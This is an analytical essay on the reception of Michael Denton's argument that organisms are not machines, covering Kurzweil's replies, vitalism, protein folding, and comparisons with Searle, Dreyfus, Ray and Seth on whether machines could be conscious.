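# Criticism and legacy of Michael Denton's argument that organisms are not machines

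## What did Denton argue, and who took notice?

Michael Denton, a British biochemist and physician born in 1943, argued in a 2002 book chapter that living things differ in kind from machines. He was responding to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had predicted that computers would match and then exceed human intelligence within a few decades, and that people would come to accept such machines as conscious. Denton thought this forecast seemed plausible because people saw organisms as very complicated machines, a view he considered wrong.

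Few people have written directly about Denton's chapter, "Organism and Machine: The Flawed Analogy". Kurzweil replied to it in the same volume, a fellow contributor cited it in a parenthesis, and a few readers mentioned it in online reviews. But Denton based his argument on specific claims about proteins and computers, which readers can now compare with what has happened since.

### The panel and the book

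In the autumn of 1998 Kurzweil gave a preview of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, at Telecosm, the technology writer George Gilder's conference at Lake Tahoe. Three people responded: the philosopher John Searle, the biologist Thomas Ray and Denton. All three were critical, in varying degrees, of what the participants called strong AI, meaning the view that a suitable machine could match human intelligence and be conscious. (Searle had coined the term for something narrower, the view that running the right program is enough for having a mind.)

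William Dembski, a mathematician and philosopher, moderated the session and described it twenty-three years later in *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), an article for the news site Mind Matters. He remembered Denton making "an interesting argument" that biologists understand single neurons poorly and are even less able to model one realistically on a computer. Neuroscientists could answer that argument by learning more about neurons, whereas Denton's 2002 chapter is about what sort of thing an organism is. But Dembski was writing from memory, and Denton may well have said more on the day, so this difference does not establish that Denton changed his case.

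The panel grew into an anthology, *Are We Spiritual Machines? Ray Kurzweil vs. the Critics of Strong AI*, which Jay Richards edited and the Discovery Institute published in 2002. The institute, a think tank in Seattle, is the center of the intelligent-design movement, whose members hold that an intelligent cause best explains certain features of living things. Kurzweil set out his forecast, four critics attacked it, and he answered them. Gilder, a co-founder of the institute, wrote a further essay with Richards. Searle argued that a computer manipulates symbols without understanding them, and Ray, in *Kurzweil's Turing Fallacy*, objected that Kurzweil neglected what is distinctive about the digital medium. Dembski, who had been the panel's neutral moderator, contributed an attack on Kurzweil's materialism.

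Denton was a slightly odd fit in this company. His first book, *Evolution: A Theory in Crisis* (1985), had influenced several founders of the intelligent-design movement, and he later became a senior fellow of the institute. Yet he has called himself an agnostic, he rejects biblical creationism, and in *Nature's Destiny* (1998) he argued that life evolved in a lawlike way, in a universe fit for it. His chapter on machines is almost entirely about biology and does not appeal to a soul.

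### The argument

Denton began by arguing that if organisms are machines in all important respects, then Kurzweil's forecast is credible. The brain would be a mechanism that engineers could copy, and a good enough copy should do what the original does, including think. The view that organisms are machines in this way is called mechanism. According to it, the arrangement and interaction of an organism's parts explain it fully, as they explain a machine.

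He then listed things that organisms do and machines do not. Organisms replicate and assemble themselves. They change form as they grow, so that the descendants of one egg cell become blood cells, neurons and other kinds of cell. Many can also rebuild lost parts, as a newt does when it regrows a limb. *Stentor*, a trumpet-shaped single-celled creature, can grow back whole from a fragment. Denton asked his readers to imagine a jumbo jet chopped into random pieces, each of which turns itself into a small but complete jet. Such a feat, he wrote, "goes beyond the wildest dreams of mechanism". He had physical machines in mind. In Tierra, a simulated world that Ray had built about ten years earlier, short programs copy themselves and evolve, but the computer running them does not make another computer.

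Denton drew on Immanuel Kant to explain why organisms have these powers and machines lack them. In the *Critique of Judgment* (1790), Kant had compared an organism with a watch. He observed that one wheel of a watch moves another but does not produce it, and that a watch does not make new watches, replace its missing parts or repair itself. Denton found nearly the same failings in modern machines. According to Kant, the parts of an organism produce and shape one another and exist only through the whole. This mutual shaping may be called reciprocal formation. Denton's wider claim, that the parts of an organism have their form and properties only within the whole, is a kind of holism.

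Proteins were his main example. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. The position of each stretch of the chain depends on forces from the other stretches, whose positions depend in turn on it. The same short run of amino acids can form a coil in one protein and a flat strand in another. A gearwheel, by contrast, has the same shape outside the gearbox as inside it, and an engineer can specify it before the rest of the machine exists. Building from such parts is called modular design, and Denton held that all our machines are modular but living things are not. The folded protein therefore has emergent properties, which its separate parts lack, and he thought the same kind of order extended from proteins through cells to whole organisms.

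Denton's last step was to extend the argument from bodies to minds. He ranked replication, regeneration and self-assembly as the "lesser" powers of life, since bacteria and pond creatures have them. He argued that if engineers cannot give a machine even these powers, nobody should expect a machine to acquire conscious self-reflection, which he ranked as a greater one.

Denton's reasoning has a gap. If organisms are machines, the forecast is credible, but it could also be credible if they are not, because some machine might become conscious by a route that no organism took. Denton therefore needs the stronger claim that the forecast is credible only if organisms are machines. He has to rely on his ranking of powers to support that claim, and the ranking looks like the least secure part of his case. It places healing low and self-reflection at the top. Evolution may have produced abilities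 in that order, but engineers have not, since a pocket calculator multiplies better than any person and cannot mend a scratch on its own case. Denton could reply that multiplication is beside the point because consciousness may depend on the same kind of organisation that lets a body heal. Perhaps it does, but he would need to establish that dependence, and examples of regeneration are not enough to do so.

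### Five claims that can be checked

Along the way Denton committed himself to statements that do not depend on anyone's intuitions about life. The numbers are added here for reference.

1. The three-dimensional structure of a protein cannot be inferred from its amino-acid sequence.
2. Nobody has designed a new functional protein of even 100 amino acids, let alone a new virus.
3. No artifact of even 100 parts shows reciprocal formation.
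4. The behaviour of a machine is wholly predictable from its parts.
5. Future computers will be "wonderfully fast calculators" without conscious rational self-reflection.

Evidence bears on these claims in different ways. Denton's remarks about designed proteins and artifacts described the situation in 2002, and later work could make them outdated without settling whether organisms are machines. His statement about predictability covers every machine, so one counterexample would refute it. The forecast about calculators has no date. Half of it also concerns consciousness, and Kurzweil had insisted in the same book that no objective test can establish with certainty whether something is conscious. Even if a computer did everything a reflective person does, Denton could still decline to call it conscious.

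### The reception

A search found no scholarly reviews of the anthology, only an online discussion from July 2002, some readers' comments, and scattered remarks by people connected with the Discovery Institute.

The International Society for Complexity, Information, and Design (ISCID), a group close to the intelligent-design movement, hosted the discussion, which centred on a question-and-answer session. According to the transcript, ISCID's *Live Moderated Chat* (2002), Kurzweil, Richards and Dembski attended. Ray, who was asleep in Kyoto, sent written comments. Denton did not take part, and nobody mentioned him or his chapter. The participants mostly discussed free will and the first-person point of view.

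Two of Kurzweil's answers still bear on Denton's case. One participant asked how he proposed to create a unified consciousness "from an assemblage of parts", which is close to Denton's worry about modular machines. Kurzweil replied that nothing inherent in biological systems prevents non-biological systems from emulating them, and that there is no clear boundary between the two. As a reply to Denton, this would flatly deny his claim without offering any argument about proteins or reciprocal formation.

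Kurzweil's other remark is a stronger objection. He pointed to the work of Edward Fredkin and Stephen Wolfram on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change step by step according to a simple rule. He said that such a system is deterministic, yet predicting what it will do takes a process as long and complex as running the system itself. If he is right, claim 4 is in doubt, since a cellular automaton is about as simple as a machine can be. How much doubt depends on what "predictable" means. Anyone who knows the rule can work out the next state, so in that limited sense the parts do determine the behaviour of the whole. But a physicist might say the same of a folding protein, and then Denton's contrast between organisms and machines would fail.

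Dembski also posted a written reply to Kurzweil, *The Primacy of the First Person*, which does mention Denton. Dembski wrote that complex systems can have emergent properties that resist any neat reduction to modules, and he cited Denton's account of protein folding, in a single parenthesis, as an example. This is the one clear endorsement of the protein example by another contributor, but Dembski's use of it doesn't help Denton's conclusion. He conceded that matter can behave in surprising, holistic ways in order to say that this was never his complaint. He was asking whether a purely material system of any kind, which would include a protein, could have a mind. Dembski therefore accepted the biology but set aside Denton's distinction between organisms and machines, preferring his own between persons and matter.

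Ordinary readers took even less notice. The Goodreads page for Kurzweil's *Are We Spiritual Machines?* shows 147 ratings, about two thirds of them four or five stars, but only eight written reviews. The two reviewers who compare the critics both put Ray first. One thought the remaining critics "not even worth reading"; the other, who had firm and rude opinions about Searle and Dembski, added, "I forgot what I thought of Denton." A third, writing in 2024, summarised the book at length and copied out the passage on regeneration without judging it. Several of the others sided with Kurzweil. Eight self-selected reviewers are not a representative sample, and their comments are better evidence that Denton's argument was obscure than of how readers judged it.

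Dembski returned to the anthology in 2021, while reviewing a newer book that was sceptical of AI. In *Are We Spiritual Machines? Are We Machines at All?*, he called the anthology "still worthy of attention", if only because the same themes and misconceptions about AI persist. He recounted the Lake Tahoe conference and quoted his own 1999 essay, but he did not mention Denton's chapter. In the companion article, he praised what Denton wrote about neurons in 1998.

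### Paley's watch

One part of Denton's chapter raised a difficulty for his publisher's side of the debate. In 1802 the clergyman William Paley had argued that anyone who finds a watch will infer a watchmaker, and that living things, being contrived in the same way, also require a designer. This argument depends on organisms resembling machines, and Denton acknowledged that it needs rethinking if they don't.

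The biologist Jonathan Wells, another fellow of the institute, faced the same problem in *Greater Than the Sum*, a 2016 essay for the magazine Salvo. He did not cite Denton, though he quoted Kant from the same discussion of organisms and watches. Wells agreed that the machine metaphor is inadequate for a whole organism. He wrote that an outside agent organises a machine, while a living thing organises itself through circular processes. For example, a cell needs cysteine, an amino acid, to make the enzyme that makes cysteine. He asked readers to imagine a laptop that begins as a few transistors on a small board, gathers materials, builds the rest of itself, and then produces more laptops.

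Wells still inferred design from isolated structures inside the cell, such as the ribosome, which makes proteins, and ATP synthase, a rotary engine that recharges the cell's energy supply. He was content to call these machines because they have precisely arranged parts and stop working when one is missing. He wrote that the self-building laptop "would certainly require more design, not less".

That last inference is doubtful, because it places organisms further along the same scale as laptops, and the Kantian contrast was meant to show that they are not on that scale. Wells also reported that two philosophers hostile to intelligent design, Massimo Pigliucci and Maarten Boudry, want biologists to drop machine metaphors altogether because the metaphors encourage thoughts of a designer. So a person's view of design can't be inferred from their view of the metaphor. Wells's position is also hard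 to reconcile with Denton's, because Wells counted ATP synthase as a machine, and it is made of proteins, Denton's main example of something that is not a machine.

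## Is the argument vitalist, and does it rest on incredulity?

Kurzweil answered Denton in the anthology itself and reused most of the answer, nearly word for word, in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. It appears there under the heading "The Criticism from Holism", in a chapter of responses to critics. In *Responses to contrarianism in AI (luddites, pessimists, and victims of negativity bias)*, Alan D. Thompson announced that he would stop answering critics of AI himself and instead reprinted large parts of Kurzweil's chapter, with the passage on Denton labelled "AI isn't biological".

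Kurzweil accused Denton of resorting to vitalism, the view that living things have powers or principles that non-living matter lacks and that mechanical explanation cannot capture. He also thought Denton had wrongly concluded that engineers could not do something because they had not yet done it.

### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil shared Denton's wonder at proteins and brains, and he accepted that living things embody a profound set of design principles. But he denied that these principles belong only to living things, and wrote that engineers can borrow them and already do.

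Kurzweil's main argument was that modularity is a matter of degree. Organisms are not completely holistic, he argued, since biologists can identify working units even among molecules, and researchers had already modelled the functions of several dozen brain regions. He also argued that machines are not completely modular, and his chief example was the genetic algorithm, which he had used in his own work. A programmer writes candidate designs as strings of code, scores their performance, discards the poor ones, and recombines and mutates the rest over many generations. Small changes accumulate throughout the design at once, rather than one subsystem at a time, and the result is often lopsided and effective, much as Denton had described proteins. Kurzweil put neural networks in the same class. He admitted that genetic algorithms were still small, with codes of tens of thousands of bits compared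 with billions for the human genome, but he expected exponential growth to close the gap within about two decades.

This is a good reply to the claim that all machines are modular, and Denton himself supplied some evidence that organisms are partly modular. Denton, Marshall and Legge (2002), in *The Protein Folds as Platonic Forms*, examined folds, the compact units of 80 to 200 amino acids from which proteins are built. They noted that most working proteins consist of two or more linked folds, and they compared these larger assemblies to Lego. On their account, each fold is holistic, but the proteins built from folds are modular. In his chapter, Denton had extended the holism from proteins to whole organisms.

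In 2002 Kurzweil also offered software viruses as machines that replicate. Denton could answer, as he could about Tierra, that a software virus copies its code and not the computer. That answer is weaker than it looks, because a biological virus also depends on machinery it does not make, and Denton counted viruses among the products of life.

Kurzweil held that emergent properties come from patterns, which can occur in any material, so explaining them does not require vitalism. He also wrote that researchers' failure so far to solve the protein folding problem was weak evidence that they never would, since they had only recently acquired the tools to see proteins in three dimensions. He estimated that modelling the forces between the atoms would take about 10¹⁴ calculations per second, and by 2005 he could add that IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer had nearly reached that speed. He reported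 that Denton, in a discussion with him, acknowledged that researchers would eventually solve the problem and guessed that they were perhaps a decade away.

Kurzweil is the only source for this conversation. If he reported it fairly, Denton did not think that predicting a protein's shape was impossible in principle, and claim 1 described the state of the art in 2002. In that case, Denton also never meant his argument against thinking machines to depend on the folding problem staying unsolved. AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes, did arrive, some years later than he guessed.

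Kurzweil's last point is that engineers who want to copy what a brain does may not need to copy its molecules. He mentioned neural implants that already worked inside people's brains "without folding any proteins". This matters to Denton's argument, which depends on a link between the way living tissue forms and the existence of minds. But the implants are weak evidence, because each one assisted a person who was already conscious. They leave open whether a wholly artificial brain would be conscious.

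### Where the reply misses

Kurzweil sometimes misread the passages he quoted. In one, Denton describes how almost all professional biologists treat an organism as no more than the sum of its parts, a view he describes in order to reject it. Kurzweil complained that Denton "is ignoring here" the emergent properties of complex processes. He then noticed that Denton believed in emergence too, and treated this as a concession.

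Kurzweil also attributed to Denton the claim that nobody had yet folded a protein of "only 100 components". In Denton's chapter, that phrase belongs to claim 3, which is about artifacts. A faster supercomputer helps with folding but does not answer the complaint about artifacts. Kurzweil's genetic algorithms were the relevant answer, but he did not connect them to that complaint.

Kurzweil was also inconsistent about genetic algorithms. Denton had written that anyone engineering a new organic form would have to specify the whole at once, designing from "the top down". Kurzweil replied that he did this routinely, and in 2002 he called genetic algorithms a top-down method. In 2005 he called them "bottom-up", two paragraphs after using the same word for the piecemeal engineering whose limits Denton had described. Either word is defensible, since the programmer scores the whole design but the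 changes happen locally. Genetic algorithms answer Denton's point only if they are considered top-down, and even then only partly, because the components they arrange, whether wires or lines of code, usually keep the same properties wherever they are placed.

Kurzweil took Denton to believe that only biological processes can create organic forms, which is perhaps the most serious misreading of the argument. Denton begins his passage about top-down design with the words "Success in engineering new organic forms" and goes on to say what such success will require, which suggests he had not ruled it out.

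### Three things that vitalism can mean

"Vitalism" can refer to a vital force, an agent outside ordinary physics that animates matter. It can also refer to irreducible organisation, meaning that nobody could work out an organism's properties by studying its parts separately. Some older biologists whom people call vitalists held that natural law fixes the forms of living things, as it fixes the forms of crystals, so that evolution reaches these forms but does not determine them.

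In his chapter, Denton plainly asserts that the organisation of living things is irreducible, but he does not assert a vital force. He only entertains vitalism, in the conditional "if the traditional vitalist position is true", though a writer who wanted nothing to do with the doctrine could have left that sentence out.

Denton defended the claim about natural law in the paper on folds. Before Darwin, Richard Owen and other anatomists had looked for "laws of form" that would explain body plans as chemistry explains compounds. Denton and his colleagues argued that protein scientists had found such laws for one class of forms, the folds of proteins. If each link in a chain of 150 amino acids could take just three positions, the chain would have 3¹⁵⁰ possible shapes, a number with 72 digits. Yet biologists sort natural folds into roughly 1,000 types. Some of these have stayed the same for billions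 of years, and unrelated sequences can fold into the same type. Denton and his co-authors accepted that Owen's generation were vitalists in that they believed life has laws of its own. They called this "a very weak form of the doctrine" and thought it compatible with materialism.

Their explanation of folding is ordinary physics. Every arrangement of the chain has an energy (strictly a free energy, which also takes account of disorder), and the chain passes through more and more stable arrangements until it reaches the one with the lowest energy. They compare this to a ball finding its way to the bottom of an irregular bowl. The energy depends on the positions of all the parts together, so the position of each part in the folded shape depends on the others. Reciprocal formation in a protein needs nothing more than that. It is still a striking difference between proteins and Lego bricks, which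 have the same shape whether or not they are joined. The biochemist Christian Anfinsen found that the first 20 amino acids of the enzyme ribonuclease form a shapeless coil on their own, but most of them form a helix when the rest of the molecule is present.

So the charge that Denton relied on a vital force fails, at least for his main example, but this defence also weakens his argument. The paper groups folds with atoms and crystals as natural forms, as opposed to artifacts such as watches. This puts salt in the same category as people, though nobody expects a salt crystal to think. If energy minimisation explains the order in a protein, that order gives no reason by itself to connect proteins with minds, or to suppose that other materials couldn't have it. *The elixir phase of chain molecule* (2018), a physics paper that also refers to "Platonic folds", reaches nearly the opposite conclusion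 to Denton's chapter. It predicts that protein-like behaviour should be achievable in several unrelated ways, which might lead to new machines and even artificial life.

It is less clear how well the Platonic thesis itself holds up. *Unified perspective on proteins*, a 2004 physics paper that includes Denton in its acknowledgements, treats the protein chain as a short tube and finds that helices and sheets are the shapes such a tube prefers when it is only just compact. That supports the idea that physics determines the available folds and evolution selects among them. But Kolodny, Pereyaslavets and colleagues (2013), in *On the universe of protein folds*, point out that classifying protein structures requires first deciding what counts as a domain, the basic unit of structure, a difficulty chemists do not face when counting elements. William Taylor, whose earlier search for "ideal forms"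 of proteins Denton and his co-authors had quoted with approval, reported in *Exploring protein fold space* (2020) that he had generated far more model structures on a lattice than nature seems to use, and left open why. If the extra shapes could really fold, then history or natural selection, as well as physics, must have determined which folds occur in nature.

Denton and his co-authors also speculated that the same idea might explain how *Stentor* regrows. It takes up to 40 hours to recover its form after microsurgery, and they suggested that it may be searching for a preferred state, as a folding protein does in about a second. This looks doubtful. A living cell uses energy continuously, so it cannot simply be settling into an energy minimum, and a dead *Stentor* is closer to that minimum than a live one.

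### Can someone draw the line without vitalism?

The philosopher Daniel Nicholson distinguishes organisms from machines without appealing to a vital force. In *Organisms ≠ Machines* (2013), he grants that both obey natural laws, convert energy into work and have parts arranged toward some end. He argues that they differ in whose end this is. A machine serves its maker or user, whereas an organism acts to keep itself in existence. Its parts produce and repair one another, and its metabolism constantly replaces its material while its organisation persists. A thermostat regulates temperature for somebody else and still exists when switched off, but an organism that stops running falls apart.

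Nicholson's best illustration comes from experiments in the 1940s on newt embryos with abnormal numbers of chromosome sets. Embryos with more sets have larger cells. One kidney duct is normally three to five cells around. In embryos with five sets, one to three large cells stretch to form the duct, and in embryos with a single set, five to eight small cells form it. The duct is the same size in each case, whereas a wall built to the same plan with bricks twice the size would be bigger.

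Nicholson does not discuss Denton, who would not welcome some of his views. Nicholson thinks a self-maintaining living system built from scratch by synthetic biologists would have purposes of its own. He also thinks the parts of an organism, taken separately, do resemble machines, because they depend on the whole organism to make and mend them. That would seem to include proteins, Denton's favourite example. Kant required the parts of an organism to produce one another as well as shape one another. The stretches of a protein chain shape one another, but the cell produces them, so they meet only half of Kant's requirement.

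A dispute from December 2002 shows how easily this kind of argument attracts the charge of vitalism. *Disconnect?* (Kelly and Talbott, 2002) ended a long debate about machines and organisms in NetFuture, a newsletter edited by Stephen Talbott. Talbott argued, much as Denton did, that a designer imposes the idea of a machine from outside on parts that stay as they were, while the parts of an organism come into being as expressions of the whole. He pointed out that people can run the same program on very different computers, and different programs on the same computer, but cannot put a horse's mind into a pig's body. The technology writer Kevin Kelly replied that anyone who had tried to move software between unlike machines would say it was exactly like putting a horse's mind into a pig's body.

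Kelly then asked what machines could lack if, as Talbott allowed, there was no limit to how life-like they might become. He said it had to be "a vital something that we can't measure". Talbott protested that he had never mentioned such a thing, and that the difference could be seen in how parts relate to the whole. But later in the exchange he wrote that once a sparrow is taken apart, it has lost "the inner being that enlivened it". That remark makes Kelly's suspicion seem reasonable. Denton is in a stronger position, because he and his co-authors could describe the relation between parts and whole in terms of energy and Anfinsen's experiments.

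Talbott and Denton share a different problem, which is that they compared organisms to things people make. Talbott explained organic wholeness by comparing it to a text, in which each word takes its sense from the passage around it, and Denton and his co-authors compared proteins to sentences. Kelly counted a book as technology, along with a watch and a Boeing 747, when he proposed asking experts to identify dismantled organisms and dismantled technology from their parts. If a poem is a good model of a whole that shapes its parts, then people already make such wholes.

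### Incredulity and the logic of the case

Kurzweil's 2005 chapter also has a section called "The Criticism from Incredulity", but in it he names the chemist Richard Smalley, not Denton. Smalley had dismissed the idea of tiny robots working in the human bloodstream as "silly". Kurzweil adds that incredulity seems to fuel many of the arguments that machines can never compare to humans, and he likens these to the resistance that met Copernicus and Darwin. He may have had Denton in mind, but a guess about why people make an argument doesn't show whether it works.

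An argument from incredulity infers that something is impossible because it is hard to imagine or because nobody has done it. Denton's example of jumbo jet fragments that repair themselves partly relies on this inference. But he also gave a reason for the engineers' failure: they specify the parts first, whereas the parts of an organism have no settled form until the whole exists. That reason may be wrong, but it means his argument does not rest on incredulity alone. His case is weaker where it moves from this claim about organisms to claims about minds.

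Inferring "machines cannot think" from "organisms are not machines" is denying the antecedent. The same reasoning would show that bats have no wings, because robins have wings and bats are not robins. The inference is valid only if Denton adds the premise that thought depends on organic order.

Denton's ranking of powers has a weakness that Kurzweil does not address when he objects that "not yet" does not mean "never". Even if engineers never build a machine that heals and replicates, Denton's conclusion follows only if nothing can have the greater power, consciousness, without the lesser ones. Even among animals, having more of one power does not always mean having more of another. Newts can regrow legs, which people cannot do, yet nobody infers from this that newts are more likely to be conscious.

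The strongest version of the argument drops the ranking. Its premises are that consciousness occurs only in things whose parts produce and maintain one another, and that computers as engineers now build them have no such parts. Its conclusion is that these computers are not conscious, however well they calculate. The argument is valid, and it doesn't require a vital force or a prediction that engineers will keep failing. But it depends almost entirely on its first premise. Every being that people are confident is conscious is an organism, which supports that premise. But all of those beings also have cells, a carbon chemistry and a common ancestry, so we can't tell from these examples which of these features matters, if any does.

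Kurzweil's reply addresses the second premise, and its strength depends on what the first premise requires. A trained neural network may qualify if parts need only adjust to one another, but nothing in Kurzweil's reply qualifies if they must physically make and repair one another. Even then, the conclusion would apply only to computers of the present kind, and not to Nicholson's synthetic organism.

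Dembski accepted Denton's biology but still thought the question of mind was open. In his 2002 reply to Kurzweil, he compared the brain to a book. Tearing out a crucial page ruins the book's sense, but the book still needs a reader, and he believed that a brain likewise needs an intelligence to interpret it. A materialist will reject that comparison, but the demand for an explanation of awareness is harder to dismiss, because an account of how amino acids come to fit together does not yet explain how anything becomes aware. Dembski made the same demand of Kurzweil, arguing that even matching every state of a brain to a state of a computer would not explain the mind, just as a lexicon matches spoken words to written ones without explaining how people communicate.

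## How does it compare with Searle's and Dreyfus's cases against AI?

Kurzweil compared Denton with Searle only in passing, complaining that Denton oversimplified his argument "in the same way that Searle does". He gave both men much the same answer. Amara Angelica (2001) posted excerpts from his reply to Searle on a mailing list before the anthology appeared, under the heading *RE: Tech Review contra Kurzweil and self as software*. In these excerpts, Kurzweil appealed to emergent patterns, as he did against Denton, and to self-organising machines.

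Apart from Kurzweil, nobody seems to have compared Denton's argument with Searle's, or with the case that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made against AI from the 1960s onwards. The other comparisons below therefore do not come from the literature on Denton.

### Searle: a program is not enough

Searle's *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980) uses the example of a program by Roger Schank of Yale that answered questions about simple stories. Given a story in which a man stormed out of a restaurant without paying for a burnt hamburger, the program could infer that he had not eaten it. Supporters of strong AI, in Searle's narrow sense, thought such a program literally understood the story.

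Searle imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and English rules for matching the symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in questions about a story. He follows the rules and passes back symbols that they read as fluent answers. He does everything a computer running the program would do but understands no Chinese, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

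In a 1999 letter to The New York Review of Books, Kurzweil made the common objection that the man is only the central processor, and that the understanding is spread across the program and the notes, just as Kurzweil's English is spread across neurons that don't understand English. Searle had already considered this objection in 1980. He argued that if the man memorised the rules and did all the work in his head, the whole system would be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. A critic can reply that the process the man is running understands Chinese even though the man does not. Searle thought this too implausible to need much of an answer, and here he relies on incredulity at least as much as Denton does.

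Kurzweil also replaced "formal symbols" in Searle's argument with "neurotransmitter concentrations", and the resulting argument seems to prove that brains understand nothing. The substitution shows that a whole can have meaning when its parts have none, but not that a computer is such a whole. Searle could also reply that we already know brains understand.

Searle's other argument is that simulating a process is not the same as causing it. A simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet. In his 1999 review of Kurzweil's book for The New York Review of Books, he added that nobody could get a computer to digest a pizza by simulating a stomach. Kurzweil replied that a well-designed artificial stomach could digest one, and that he wanted an equally functional re-creation of the brain. The artificial stomach helps Searle's case more than Kurzweil's, because it would have to do real chemistry on the pizza.

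Searle wrote that people are machines that think, and that an artifact with neurons sufficiently like ours could think too. Some other chemistry might also work, just as photosynthesis might be possible without chlorophyll. The artifact would need the brain's power to cause consciousness, which he thought no program could supply by itself.

Searle accepts that the brain is a machine and Denton does not, although the disagreement is partly about words. Searle calls any physical system with the right causal powers a machine, while Denton means something with a modular design, so a brain could be a machine in Searle's sense but not in Denton's. They also object to different things about computers. Searle objects that a program is purely formal, so that even water pipes could run it, whereas Denton objects to the way engineers put the hardware together. A computer that grew from a single cell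 and could heal itself would answer much of Denton's objection, but Searle would still deny that running a program made it conscious.

Progress in AI therefore affects their arguments differently. In the 1999 review, Searle granted, for the sake of argument, everything Kurzweil had predicted about computing power, but called it irrelevant to consciousness. He said the same of neural networks, since a machine that manipulates symbols can carry out any computation a network can. Denton, by contrast, had listed things engineers had not yet done, and later engineers could do some of them.

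This means that no engineering result could count against Searle's argument or support it. In *Jon Searle* (2002), a blogger discussing his chapter in the anthology complained that the Chinese Room was "no better an argument now than it has ever been". Searle also left open which features of the brain give it its causal powers, whereas Denton at least had a candidate in reciprocal formation.

### Dreyfus: understanding needs a situation

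Dreyfus, a colleague of Searle's at Berkeley, attacked Schank's restaurant program too. In the 1979 edition of *What Computers Can't Do*, he asked whether it would know that the waitress was wearing clothes, or that the customer ate with his mouth and not his ear, and credited the questions to Searle. Programmers could add these facts, but Dreyfus thought they would never finish, because people get around a restaurant using bodily skills and a background of shared practices that nobody has written down as rules, rather than by consulting a list of facts.

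Dreyfus's best example is a chair. Something is a chair because of its place among tables, meals, tired people and the ways a body bends. If our knees bent backwards like a flamingo's, he wrote, chairs would not be for sitting on. He thought AI researchers had wrongly assumed that they could break knowledge into separate facts that mean the same thing in every context.

This assumption amounts to modular design applied to knowledge, and Dreyfus's objection to it resembles what Denton wrote about proteins. Dreyfus denied that a fact has a settled meaning outside a situation, much as Denton denied that a stretch of a protein has a settled shape outside the whole molecule. But Dreyfus's holism is about understanding from the start, whereas Denton has to argue from the shapes of molecules to conclusions about minds. Dreyfus's focus leaves him with less to say about consciousness. He mostly asked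 whether machines could behave intelligently, and a machine's behaviour can show that he was wrong.

Like Denton, Dreyfus relied on a record of failure. In a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, he compared AI to alchemy, and he later likened its early successes to climbing a tree and claiming progress towards the moon. But his explanation for the failures applied mainly to programs built from explicit rules and facts, and he changed his assessment when researchers returned to neural networks in the 1980s.

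In *Making a Mind versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, allowed that neural networks might show how people can act intelligently without a theory of the world. A network learns from examples by adjusting many connections together and need not store what it learns as separate facts. The brothers were conceding that Dreyfus's main objection to symbolic AI did not apply to networks.

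Dreyfus still doubted that networks would generalise as people do. Any set of examples fits many patterns, and he thought that human needs and bodies help determine which ones seem sensible to us. He liked a story, probably apocryphal, about an army network that seemed to have learned to spot tanks among trees. It had in fact learned to tell sunny weather from cloudy, because the photographs with tanks were taken on a different day from those without. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart suggested that a network might need human desires and emotions, and a humanlike body, before it could learn from experience as people do. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (2007), Dreyfus still argued that a machine would need a detailed model of human embodiment.

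Dreyfus died in 2017, before chatbots trained on huge amounts of text became common. These chatbots can answer his questions about the waitress without ever having had a body, which is strong evidence against the idea that a machine needs one to show common sense. A follower of Dreyfus could reply that they get their common sense from text written by people with bodies. That may explain how they succeed, but it gives no reason to expect them to fail.

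Denton's requirement is harder to meet than Dreyfus's. Dreyfus asked for a body with needs and skills but did not require it to have grown from an egg. A sufficiently humanlike robot built in a factory might satisfy him, but it would still be a machine in Denton's sense.

### Ray: a different kind of intelligence

Among the critics in the anthology, Ray came closest to Denton on the biology. Ray asked how anyone could copy a serotonin molecule into silicon, and he argued that a brain's structure is inseparable from its function. For example, a neuron's membrane holds the cell together and carries its signals, while the bloodstream keeps the brain alive and delivers hormones that form part of its signalling. He thought a copy in the original carbon chemistry might work, given a body and some way to start it, but a metal copy would be only an intricate moving sculpture.

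Yet Ray still thought machines might become intelligent. He imagined a world of robots who know nothing of carbon-based life. One of them brings in a flask of methane, ammonia, hydrogen and water and asks whether they could build a computer from it. The robot engineers might propose molecular switches, but they would never think of neurons. Ray believed that people are equally unable to guess what intelligence would look like in a digital medium. He proposed letting programs evolve in "wildlife reserves" that use spare computing time, hoping that something intelligent and quite alien would emerge.

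He was unsure it would. The programs that had evolved so far contained at most several thousand bits of genetic information, and he saw no evidence that people would be able to design intelligent software. His doubt about design has held up poorly. Language models don't fit his alternative very well either, since they learned to converse from human writing and weren't copied from a brain.

Denton's reasoning leaves out at least one route to intelligent machines, Ray's digital evolution. Denton could answer that Ray is discussing intelligence, whereas his own conclusion is about conscious self-reflection.

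### Seth and the case for life

Anil Seth (2025), a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, relies on this distinction in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. He treats intelligence as what a system does, and considers a system conscious if there is something it is like to be that system. He accepts that computers can be intelligent, but thinks consciousness probably depends on being alive. In a 2026 essay, *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, he notes that nobody, as far as he knows, has called AlphaFold conscious, although it works rather like a language model. He suspects that people attribute consciousness to language models because they use language.

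Seth takes the name "biological naturalism" from Searle, who used it for the view that conscious states are higher-level properties of processes in the brain. In Seth's version, only living things can be conscious, though some may not be. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) describes biological naturalism as gaining support. Seth calls it a minority view and admits that he has no conclusive argument for it.

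Seth begins by arguing that brains, unlike computers, have no clean division between hardware and software. Some neurons, for example, apparently fire to clear their own metabolic waste. He infers that a perfect silicon replacement for such a neuron would need a metabolism too. That inference seems too quick, because a replacement might only have to fire at the right moments, whatever the cause. But the right moments depend on the chemistry of a living cell.

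Seth's positive case starts from the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and corrects its predictions. Some of these predictions concern the inside of the body and help keep quantities such as heart rate and blood oxygen within safe limits. Seth suggests that emotions and moods are what this regulation feels like. Even single cells maintain themselves, continually rebuilding the material they are made of. He contrasts this with a car factory, which does not produce itself.

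The factory serves the same purpose here as the watch did for Kant and Denton. But Seth also proposes a link between how an organism makes itself and what it feels, which is missing from Denton's chapter. He does not need to rank the powers of life to make this link. He also explicitly rejects vitalism and allows that a living system might not be made of carbon.

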